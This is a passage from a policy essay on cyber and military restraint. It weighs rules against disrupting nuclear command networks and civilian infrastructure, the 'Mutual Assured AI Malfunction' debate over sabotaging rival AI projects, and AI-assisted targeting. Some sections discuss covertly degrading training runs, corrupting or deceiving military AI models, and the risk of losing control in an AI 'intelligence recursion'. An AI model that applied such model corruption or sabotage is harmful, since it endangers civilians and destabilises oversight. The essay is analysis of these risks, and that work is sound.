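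Matteucci accepts that nuclear threats might deter openly hostile attacks. The United States has threatened to respond with nuclear weapons to attacks on its command systems, and Russia has made a similar threat. Russia's published principles, as quoted by Deep Cuts, a commission of arms control experts, listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. Such statements may be partly bluff, but A should take them seriously when it estimates the possible loss.

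Matteucci's analysis conflicts with Acton's hope that fear of retaliation in kind would enforce an agreement among nuclear powers. If Matteucci is right, a state should be very reluctant to retaliate that way. A rival's intrusion into a state's nuclear network doesn't make the rival's own network any safer to attack, and a second intrusion during a crisis may be more dangerous than the first. So the rule should forbid disrupting nuclear networks, even in retaliation.

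A's restraint does nothing to secure A's systems. Matteucci recommends assuming that intruders will get in and, if there isn't enough money and expertise to protect every system, concentrating them on a "thin line" of the most vital ones. A can also test its staff cheaply. In a 2011 experiment that Matteucci cites, US officials left discs and USB drives in a car park, and people plugged 60% of those they picked up into office computers.

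### Power grids and other civilian services

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary UN norms. Under one norm, a state should not break international law with cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms on 23 December 2015. That day, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in an attack that the United States later blamed on Russian military intelligence.

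The norm is also vague. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that each state decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure, and many don't publish their decisions. German cybersecurity law, for example, includes only some hospitals. Someone who followed the norm and German law to the letter might conclude that disrupting a small hospital was acceptable, although patients could die. A state writing its own rule can avoid this problem by protecting all hospitals, including those the rival's law leaves out.

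Volt Typhoon is a hacking campaign against American infrastructure that the United States attributes to China. In February 2024 US agencies said the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, some of them at least five years earlier, and were preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis or war. China denies responsibility.

The UN norm is about damaging or impairing infrastructure, and the hackers in this campaign are not publicly known to have done either. They seem to have exploited a gap in the norm rather than broken it, although the campaign is often treated as proof that China ignores it. International law doesn't clearly close the gap, since the Tallinn Manual, a study of how that law applies to cyber operations, concludes that it doesn't prohibit espionage as such. Interface proposes to cover such cases with a "red flag" for planting malware or establishing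 lasting access in civilian systems in order to disrupt them later.

If a rival has planted access in A's grid, one argument for A doing the same in the rival's grid is deterrence. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2018 that the United States was developing the ability to disrupt rivals' energy, water and finance systems, and that this helped deter large-scale cyberattacks and would allow a response if deterrence failed.

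But deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and a rival that already thinks A's hackers are excellent doesn't need to find their code in a particular substation to be deterred. If A reveals the code to make the threat clearer, the rival will remove it. Access to the rival's grid also doesn't remove the rival's hackers from A's grid. A's engineers would do more good by searching their own networks, and A can threaten retaliation by other means.

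A power grid may also supply nuclear forces. Perkovich and colleagues count power supplies as part of nuclear command and control. A planner who wants to black out a port may not know that the substation serving it also feeds a missile base.

Officials applying a rule on civilian services would have to consider when and where an outage would happen and how long it would last. Interface compares a temporary blackout in Rome on a mild autumn afternoon with one in Kyiv in freezing weather or one in Manila during a heatwave. A planner who counts only the damage to machines would rate all three the same.

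Written as instructions to A's officials, the rules might look like this:

| | Nuclear command networks | Violent attacks | Civilian services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No disruption of networks that carry launch orders or missile warnings, even shared ones, and no false data | No first cyberattack likely to kill civilians | No disruption of power, water or hospitals, and no access planted for that purpose |
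| Exceptions | Spying, if the head of government approves; disruption, but not false data, after the rival has used nuclear weapons | A lawful response to an attack of the same kind, but not against nuclear networks | Ordinary spying; in war, supplies that serve only military targets |
| What A gives up | A way to delay missiles or confuse their commanders | Surprise | A ready-made blackout at the start of a war |
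| How officials apply it | Independent reviewers assume discovery, and the head of government decides | Engineers and doctors estimate deaths, including indirect ones | Planners show what each intrusion is for and whom an outage would affect |

In A's crisis, officials don't know whether the network carries nuclear orders. The rule must set how likely that has to be before it applies, because it would hardly ever apply if officials had to be certain, and it would cover almost every military network if any doubt were enough. A one in ten chance, as in the earlier example, seems a reasonable threshold to start with, because the loss would be so large if the network did carry nuclear orders.

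### A satellite with two jobs

Suppose the rival has a satellite that detects nuclear launches and also helps its conventional missiles find A's ships. Schneider's pledge would leave the satellite unprotected. Acton's procedure would send any plan to attack it to senior officials. Perkovich and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could agree to spare satellites used for warning and other strategic purposes. This would be easier than protecting all nuclear command systems, because neither side would have to say which satellites serve nuclear forces. They also mention a partial ban that would forbid spoofing (feeding a system false signals) but permit jamming (drowning out real ones).

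States have good reason to treat jamming a satellite differently from spoofing its signals. A jammed satellite usually works again after the jamming stops, and its operators know they have lost the signal, whereas spoofing can lead them to trust false information.

Schneider, a former air force officer, told Texas National Security Review about her first job, watching a screen in South Korea for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that time of day, and that they tended to fail in a particular way. She could disbelieve one track and still trust the rest of the picture. With far more sensors today, she thinks she would have to believe everything or nothing.

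Jamming is still dangerous, because the rival may think A is blinding it before a nuclear strike. A should look for ways to protect its ships without interfering with the satellite, such as using decoys or jamming the missiles' own receivers. If none of these work, A will probably lose some ships that it could have saved by jamming the satellite. This is one of the clearest cases in which restraint leads to deaths, and a government that adopts the rule should accept this in advance.

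### Spying for reassurance

An exception for spying on nuclear networks is harder to justify than it seems. A wants to know whether its rival is preparing to launch. Satellites and intercepted signals can help, but Acton notes that no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously, whereas an intruder in a network might.

Suppose A has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a launch is imminent and striking first. Access to the rival's network would halve this, removing 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the rival has a 20% chance of finding the intrusion, and discovery would lead to grave escalation 2% of the time, spying adds 0.4 points, so on balance it makes war slightly less likely. But if A's other sources had already reduced the chance of a false alarm to 0.4%, access would remove only 0.2 points and make war more likely overall.

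The reassurance may also be false. Acton points out that a state could use an intrusion into its networks to feed misinformation to the intruder. A rival that has found A's software might leave it in place and make its command post look calm to A while moving its missiles out of their bases.

Perkovich and colleagues consider a complete ban on hacking into nuclear networks to collect intelligence, which would leave satellites and other methods available. A slightly looser rule seems better. It would let the head of government approve such spying if no other source will do, but would bar state A's hackers from breaking into a nuclear network during a crisis, when the rival's engineers are searching hardest for intruders. If A is already inside, leaving may not remove every trace, so it protects A less than staying out would have.

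### Access that matters only in war

Some access is useful only in war. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war this year, and A's dormant code in the rival's missile command network has a 50% chance of still working if war comes. If the code would be worth 400 to A in a war where it works, its expected value this year is 2.

There is also a 5% chance of a crisis, and a 20% chance that the rival finds the code during one, which makes a 1% chance of discovery at the worst time. With a possible loss of 10,000, A should leave the code out if discovery would lead to grave escalation more than 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why such access is worth less than planners may think. A bears the risk every year and benefits only if there is a war, when using the code would itself risk nuclear escalation.

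A blackout caused by code planted in a civilian power company might be worth only 40 to A in a war, so the code has an average value of 0.2. But the rival could respond with sanctions and hacking of its own even without a crisis. If it has a 20% chance of finding the code in any given year, and its response would do A 100 in harm, planting the code is a mistake once discovery is more than 1% likely to provoke that response. The case against dormant access in civilian grids therefore holds even without the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, because the access is worth so little.

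A can still prepare without breaking in, by training its hackers, studying the equipment that the rival buys and keeping tools ready. But if a war began, it would need weeks or months to get into the network, and might never succeed.

### Whether to announce the rules

A government can adopt all of this in secret. Perkovich and colleagues expect strict oversight to make leaders more careful even if no other country knows, because a well-briefed leader doesn't want to explain a disaster. Secret rules are also easy to change, which helps if they turn out badly but lets the next government drop them unnoticed.

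Announcing them would let allies and domestic critics complain about breaches. If the rival believes the promise, it might also be less likely to blame A for a third country's intrusion. The American experts' doubts about Chinese promises suggest that a declaration may achieve little between these two governments.

A public rule may also help the rival protect other targets. If A promises to spare any network that carries nuclear orders, the rival could send orders to its tank units over the same network. Sharing a network already gives some protection, and the promise would make that protection more certain. But sharing would also expose the rival's nuclear forces to more accidents, and few governments would rebuild a command system because of an enemy's promise.

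A precise list of protected networks would also show the rival how much A knows about them, while a vague promise would let each side interpret it differently. According to Schneider's slides, the things that make a threshold strong include agreed definitions, a long record of compliance, and punishment at home for breaking the rule. A new unilateral declaration has at most the last of these.

The most sensible compromise is to publish the principle and keep the target lists secret. A could state that it will not disrupt nuclear command networks or falsify missile warnings, and that only its head of government can approve spying on those networks. Acton recommends that states reassure one another about the level at which they make such decisions. But if the rival then finds A's software in a nuclear network, it will assume that A's leader approved the intrusion, which may alarm it more than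 the work of an overeager hacking unit would.

Perkovich and colleagues suggest the more modest step of leaders telling each other privately that they would regard interference with their nuclear command systems as a grave threat, and understand that the other side would too. Even this would require officials to explain the danger to their own leaders first.

No nuclear-armed government appears to have publicly renounced hacking its rivals' nuclear command networks. The UN working group on the 2015 norms ended in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum, but the norms remain voluntary. In December 2025 Interface noted that American and British officials had said their countries would carry out more offensive cyber operations. Both countries could still put particular targets off limits. A government that attacks more often has more need of such limits, but its rivals also have more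 reason to doubt any it announces.

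## Sabotage of a rival's AI

A state that spares its rival's nuclear networks and hospitals may still want to attack the rival's AI projects. Restraint is harder to defend here because doing nothing could also end in catastrophe. A state loses little by leaving a rival's power grid alone, but it might never recover if it holds back while the rival builds an AI that would let the rival dominate it.

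### Why a state might attack

The main fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could provide this advantage. The paper distinguishes two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building effective missile defences.

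Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state only a few months behind its rival could quickly fall much further behind in what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI without human help. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of it would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

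The second fear is that the rival will lose control of its system. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the likely result of a full-speed recursion, and it would endanger every country, including the developer's allies. They recall that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Leaders who fear losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

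Governments have considered attacks for similar reasons before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but held back. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the United States came to accept it. Because the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, China's bomb could not give China dominance. The precedent is therefore less reassuring for a state that expects to have nothing comparable to its rival's AI.

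### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think these fears will lead states to sabotage each other's most threatening projects, and that the prospect of sabotage can keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They assume that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, that other states could see the project coming, and that they could disable it fairly easily. They also assume that these states would rather risk a fight than risk being dominated. If all this is true and everyone knows it, a state has little reason to bid for dominance, because its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds.

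The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's project pre-emptively, because of what it may become, rather than in retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The original paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

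1. Espionage against developers and their staff.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run, or the theft of a finished model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep a dispute from escalating, they propose that states explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to put large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and unpredictable governments, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. In future, an AI inspector might examine a site and report only whether it complied, without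 revealing the owner's secrets.

One proposed measure is an agreement between states not to fortify their data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Fortifying them would also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

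"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary pause in AI development because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the pause, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. This is a strong argument against relying on reciprocity, but not against unilateral restraint.

### What sabotage would have to achieve

In the two-state model, A should refrain if the expected loss from escalation exceeds the benefit of the operation. Sabotage benefits A by reducing the danger from the rival's AI. But the rival can repair a data centre and restart a training run, so A may gain only a delay.

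Suppose a war and a disaster caused by the rival's AI would be equally bad for A, and a delay would cut the risk of such a disaster by a tenth. Suppose also that covert sabotage adds a 0.5% risk of war, and a missile strike on a data centre adds 5%.

| Chance that the rival's AI leads to disaster for A | Danger removed by the delay | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | Worthwhile | Breaks even |
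| 20% | 2 points | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 5% | 0.5 points | Breaks even | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | 0.1 points | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

If a strike removed half the danger instead of a tenth, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 10%. If A thinks an uncontrolled AI would be ten times as bad as the war it is risking, covert sabotage breaks even at a 0.5% chance of disaster. In this model, whether A should hold back therefore depends on how likely it thinks disaster is, how much of the danger its action would remove, and how bad the disaster would be compared with war.

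A has to estimate the chance of disaster by multiplying several guesses. Say there is a 40% chance that the rival gets far ahead, a 25% chance that such a lead would defeat A's nuclear deterrent, and a 30% chance that the rival would then use it to end A's independence. That makes 3%, and adding 2% for loss of control brings the total to 5%, at which covert sabotage breaks even. Two officials could agree about everything else, including the rival's intentions, and still disagree about sabotage if they differed on the chance that the lead would defeat the deterrent. An official who put it at 75% would get a total of 11% and favour sabotage, while one who put it at 5% would get 2.6% and hold back.

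Experts disagree most about that middle figure. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. Capabilities may keep advancing without a sudden jump, the trailing country may steal the leader's models, and nuclear forces can probably be protected well enough to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also expects AI to bring many small advantages at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries must still be tested and new weapons manufactured, so a theoretical advantage could take years to matter. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence.

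Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. States can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. The companies' plans to automate research are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence that the result would defeat a submarine fleet. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM accepts that two countries would have less reason to attack each other's projects if the gap between them were sure to stay small.

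The two fears also lead to different policies. If A fears domination, it can use a delay to catch up. But catching up may not help if A fears that someone will lose control, since A could lose control of its own system just as easily. In that case, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to make AI safer or to reach an agreement. Sabotage could even make a loss of control more likely. Patell and Guest note that governments that fear falling behind may develop AI more recklessly, and a developer that has just lost three months to sabotage may well cut its safety tests first.

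Another risk is that covert sabotage of training, meant to make a rival's AI less capable, might make it less controllable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without interference, which helps to hide an attack. But for the same reason, A can't be sure what it has done to the rival's system, and a state worried about loss of control should be very reluctant to take that chance. The rival may also mistake an ordinary failed training run for sabotage, especially if A has announced a policy of sabotage.

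### Recognising a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that A may not know when to act. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are easier to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to build than its American competitors, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. Breakthroughs could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to report, or from any of a dozen or more laboratories spread over many sites.

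Arnold's fourth problem is that the spying itself could cause trouble, because an agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its findings. The target therefore can't tell whether A is monitoring it or trying to overtake it.

A may be dominated if it misses a rival's bid for dominance, but it may start a needless conflict if it mistakes a new national cloud service for a superintelligence project. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is making such a bid this year. A's analysts would raise the alarm in 80% of such cases, but also in 20% of the cases where the rival is doing ordinary work. The chance of a real bid after an alarm would then be only about 17%, so if A attacked after every alarm, about five in six attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat.

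Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but A must still decide whether to attack using the same poor information. Their better answer is that states should use inspections to improve that information. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 2%, an alarm would mean a 68% chance of a real bid. A state that wants to keep sabotage as a last resort therefore has a strong reason to seek transparency first.

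### Where the line would be

Even with perfect information, A would not know how much progress is too much. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in steps, and each step may seem too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if this were happening in a rival state. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months to years, and that with enough transparency states could agree on earlier red lines.

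They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely.

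The power grid is a weak example, because rivals may have left it alone for many other reasons. And vagueness helps the state making a threat more than the officials who must carry it out. Even "without human help" is hard to apply, because a company could keep twenty people in the building to approve whatever the AIs propose, and A's analysts would have to judge from abroad whether those people were really in charge. Unlike a court, a government about to lose its chance to act can't hear both sides before it decides what is reasonable.

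### Whether sabotage buys enough time

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined rival, which could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr, who works at RAND, and two colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

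Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide or bury. They also say that most laboratories have poor security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. They argue that MAIM is useful even if the rival continues its project, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and may choose safer methods if the riskiest ones are the most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores every warning, other states at least learn how determined it is.

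On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack knocked out two of the three separate zones in Amazon's UAE region, and the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

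Amazon warned within days of the drone strikes that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September. Some customers' data was permanently lost, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

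Six months is a long time in AI development, so on this evidence a strike could delay a rival for longer than Wildeford and Delaney suggest. But the war and the reported second attack may have prolonged the outage. Amazon also told its customers to move their work to other regions, and a well-funded AI project would do the same if it had spare chips elsewhere. A strike on one building could therefore delay such a project for no longer than the repairs take, and the real delay might be a few weeks.

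Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, but not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was chosen for its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Several news organisations had reported that American forces were using Claude, an Anthropic AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Nobody outside the two governments and Amazon seems to know whether the strikes affected this work. Sean Gorman, an air force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps sensitive American government operations inside the United States. Gorman thinks Iran mainly wanted to cause economic pain and put political pressure on Washington.

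The damage fell largely on civilians, as banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. A data centre that trains AI for an army may also host a hospital's records, so a rule that protects civilian services would already forbid some attacks on data centres.

The biggest gap in this evidence for A's decision is about escalation. Iran was already at war when it attacked, and the buildings it hit were in third countries. A can't infer from this case how a nuclear-armed state would react in peacetime to a missile strike on its most important AI project at home.

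The strikes may also have weakened one of MAIM's stability measures. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to treat fortification as a warning sign. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. A country that has just been bombed has an ordinary reason to build underground, so other states will find it harder to infer anything from such construction.

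### Threats that invite an attack

If A makes it known that it will sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence, its rival might hide its work, hurry to finish before A notices, or attack A's projects first, which could leave A worse off. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike and therefore wants to strike sooner. Mazarr and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They argue that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM would make attacking first a standing policy.

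The rival can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American policy that left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear war, and if Washington expects this, China's threat of sabotage won't deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threatening sabotage is self-defence against a rival's bid for dominance, which is the real aggression. They think escalation is unavoidable among rational states that don't cooperate, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war to falling hopelessly behind. Limited, well-understood steps of increasing severity would give such states an alternative to war. They also expect the threat of sabotage to make agreements possible, since no state will open its data centres to inspectors without a strong reason.

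They are probably right that a state that could do nothing about a rival's project would become desperate and more dangerous. But most of the benefits they describe come from communication and inspection, and A can pursue both without attacking anything. As with power grids, A's known skill at hacking also deters the rival to some extent, even if A privately decides to hold back.

As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit themselves not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and Washington could adopt this as its own doctrine. He combines the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. A state would spread out and protect its data centres, secure its infrastructure and make sure it could always retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller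 (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt.

Resilience is the closest thing A has to a safer substitute for sabotage. If A's submarines can survive whatever the rival's AI might invent, A has much less to fear from the rival's lead. Spending on resilience also protects A from sabotage by a rival that has not promised restraint. But resilience is little use against an uncontrolled superintelligence, and it conflicts with MAIM, in which states deliberately stay vulnerable to sabotage. A data centre that is hard to attack is also often hard to inspect. A could reduce the conflict by hardening its power grid and nuclear forces first, since that would not hide an AI project.

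A strike on a data centre therefore seems unwise for A except under very pessimistic assumptions about the rival's AI. Covert sabotage is harder to judge. The consequences are less serious if it goes wrong, but it relies on intelligence that A is unlikely to have, and it may leave the rival with a damaged system that nobody understands. Espionage is easier to justify than either, because better knowledge of the rival's progress makes a mistaken attack less likely.

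### Reassurance from the leading state

If A is ahead of its rival instead of behind, it has to worry that others will attack its projects, and it may want to convince them that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. They call this threat "trampling".

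Private companies are building the most advanced American AI, but rivals may not distinguish them from the government. When an AI from Google DeepMind beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the win as a sign of American state power.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider reassurance hopeless because American promises would not comfort Russia, for example. Patell and Guest think this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately, but they identify two serious obstacles. The first, the power-shift problem, is that a state has to keep its promise after it has become far more powerful, when a penalty that seems large today may be trivial. In their mathematical model, an aggressive leader keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 5,000 to such a leader and the penalty,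 a ruined reputation, is only 50, the leader will break its promise.

The second obstacle, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A new government may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. No government has ever held that much power, so rivals have no past behaviour to judge by and may assume the worst.

Patell and Guest's most ambitious solution is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling impossible or nearly so. A could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even on the government's orders. Neither is feasible yet. Developers can't reliably make AI refuse requests, and AI that is good at science in general may invent a new weapon without any special ability to design weapons. Rivals would have to confirm that every system they know of complies and that A has no secret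 systems. The guarantee would also have to hold when one AI helps build the next. Making AI behaviour that permanent could be dangerous, because nobody could correct a mistake.

They also suggest that A could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If A attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A would then risk losing something it would still value after becoming powerful, though a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take the chips back. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules that AI systems follow, and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Even these can backfire, because special rules for AI-designed weapons may convince rivals that such weapons are coming.

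These obstacles are worst if the rival is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But the rival will have doubts about whether such an advantage is possible, whether A will get it and whether A would use it to trample the rival, and each doubt lowers the danger it sees. Suppose the rival would lose 4,000 in a war and 10,000 if trampled. It should attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 40%. If it is 80% sure on each of the three points, the chance is 51% and it attacks. A then needs to lower only the last figure, to 60%, to bring the chance down to 38%. If the rival is only 50% sure on each point, the chance is 12.5% and A hardly needs to do anything. A's promise may also not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

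This is encouraging about war but less so about sabotage, which is much less risky for the rival. If covert sabotage would remove a tenth of the danger and add a 0.5% risk of war, the rival gains from it whenever the chance of being trampled is above 2%. Reassurance good enough to prevent a war could therefore fail to stop the rival from interfering with A's training runs. A promise about how A would use its AI would not reassure a rival whose main fear is that A will lose control of it. That rival would want evidence about A's safety measures.

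### Misleading military AI

Armed forces also use finished AI systems to sort intelligence, recognise targets or warn of attack. An enemy may want to cause errors in these systems rather than delay them, either by feeding them false information or by corrupting the model. Commanders could then mistakenly believe they are under attack, or miss a real attack.

Patell and Guest discuss this danger in connection with "active shields", hypothetical weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Such a weapon has to detect whether an attack has taken place. An enemy would want to hide its attack from the weapon, while the weapon's own government might want to fake one so that it could strike first. Hiding a real attack may only require jamming a signal, whereas faking one may require forging messages that carry proof of their origin. With radar and other physical sensors, however, creating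 a false alarm can be easier than hiding every trace of a real attack. Current AI systems are vulnerable to this kind of deliberate deception, and Patell and Guest cite experts who expect the weakness to persist unless researchers focus on it.

Not all sabotage of a rival's AI deserves a rule against it. Armies have always tried to fool each other, and a decoy that deceives an AI looking for tanks is much like a dummy tank that deceives a pilot. Several RAND researchers, including Burdette (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommend that the American military use AI to deceive opponents and to resist cyberattacks. A state that gave up all such deception would lose soldiers for little benefit.

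The danger is greater when the deception affects nuclear warning. Schneider is concerned that a few false reports could destroy trust in a whole warning system. That concern is stronger if an AI has combined the reports, because operators may be unable to trace which ones influenced its conclusion. The rule against falsifying missile warnings should therefore hold whether a person or a machine reads them.

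Corrupting a model is also riskier than deceiving one sensor. A decoy ship misleads whoever is watching that stretch of sea, but a corrupted model can make errors wherever the rival uses it. The reports about Claude suggest armed forces may use one general-purpose model for several different jobs. If A corrupts such a model so that it overlooks A's ships, A can't be sure the model will still recognise a satellite launch as harmless.

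## AI that selects targets or runs operations

A state that does not interfere with its rival's AI must still decide how much to rely on its own. AI can find targets, rank them, recommend what to do about them and carry out attacks. Armed forces already use it for the first three, and each of the four uses affects the risk of escalation differently.

### From finding a target to attacking it

The American Maven Smart System searches images and other data for possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that, with its help, twenty people in an army corps matched the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short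 time.

AI mainly increases the number of targets a force can find and hit. The more it hits, the more likely it is that one of them is something the enemy considers vital. Software that recognises radars can't determine from an image whether one of them also warns of nuclear attack. An analyst might know, but has less time for each target as the number grows.

Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to check each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of certainty Israeli commanders chose to require. If so, people made the crucial decision before the software ran. Officials' earlier choices also affect the risk of escalation. If state A ranks targets only by military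 value, a satellite that guides its rival's conventional missiles and also detects nuclear launches may come near the top. It will rank lower only if A's officials have set the software to account for the danger of frightening the rival, and nobody has good data on that danger.

When software recommends a strike, a lot depends on how well people check its advice. They may trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and in a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could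 change the answer. In the easier rounds where the AI disagreed with a cadet's first answer, the cadet wrongly gave in 3.9% of the time and wrongly held out 44% of the time. The figures for the comparison group were 9% and 45%.

This is mildly reassuring about human approval, but the cadets judged only ten aircraft each in a short survey. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day will be more tired. Earlier research also found that people make more errors of this kind when the system is almost always right, so human approval may become a weaker check as AI improves. Ignoring a machine that is right can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

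The experiment also leaves out the judgement that matters most for escalation, which is how a frightened government will react to losing a radar. An officer cannot look that up the way a cadet can compare a wing with a picture.

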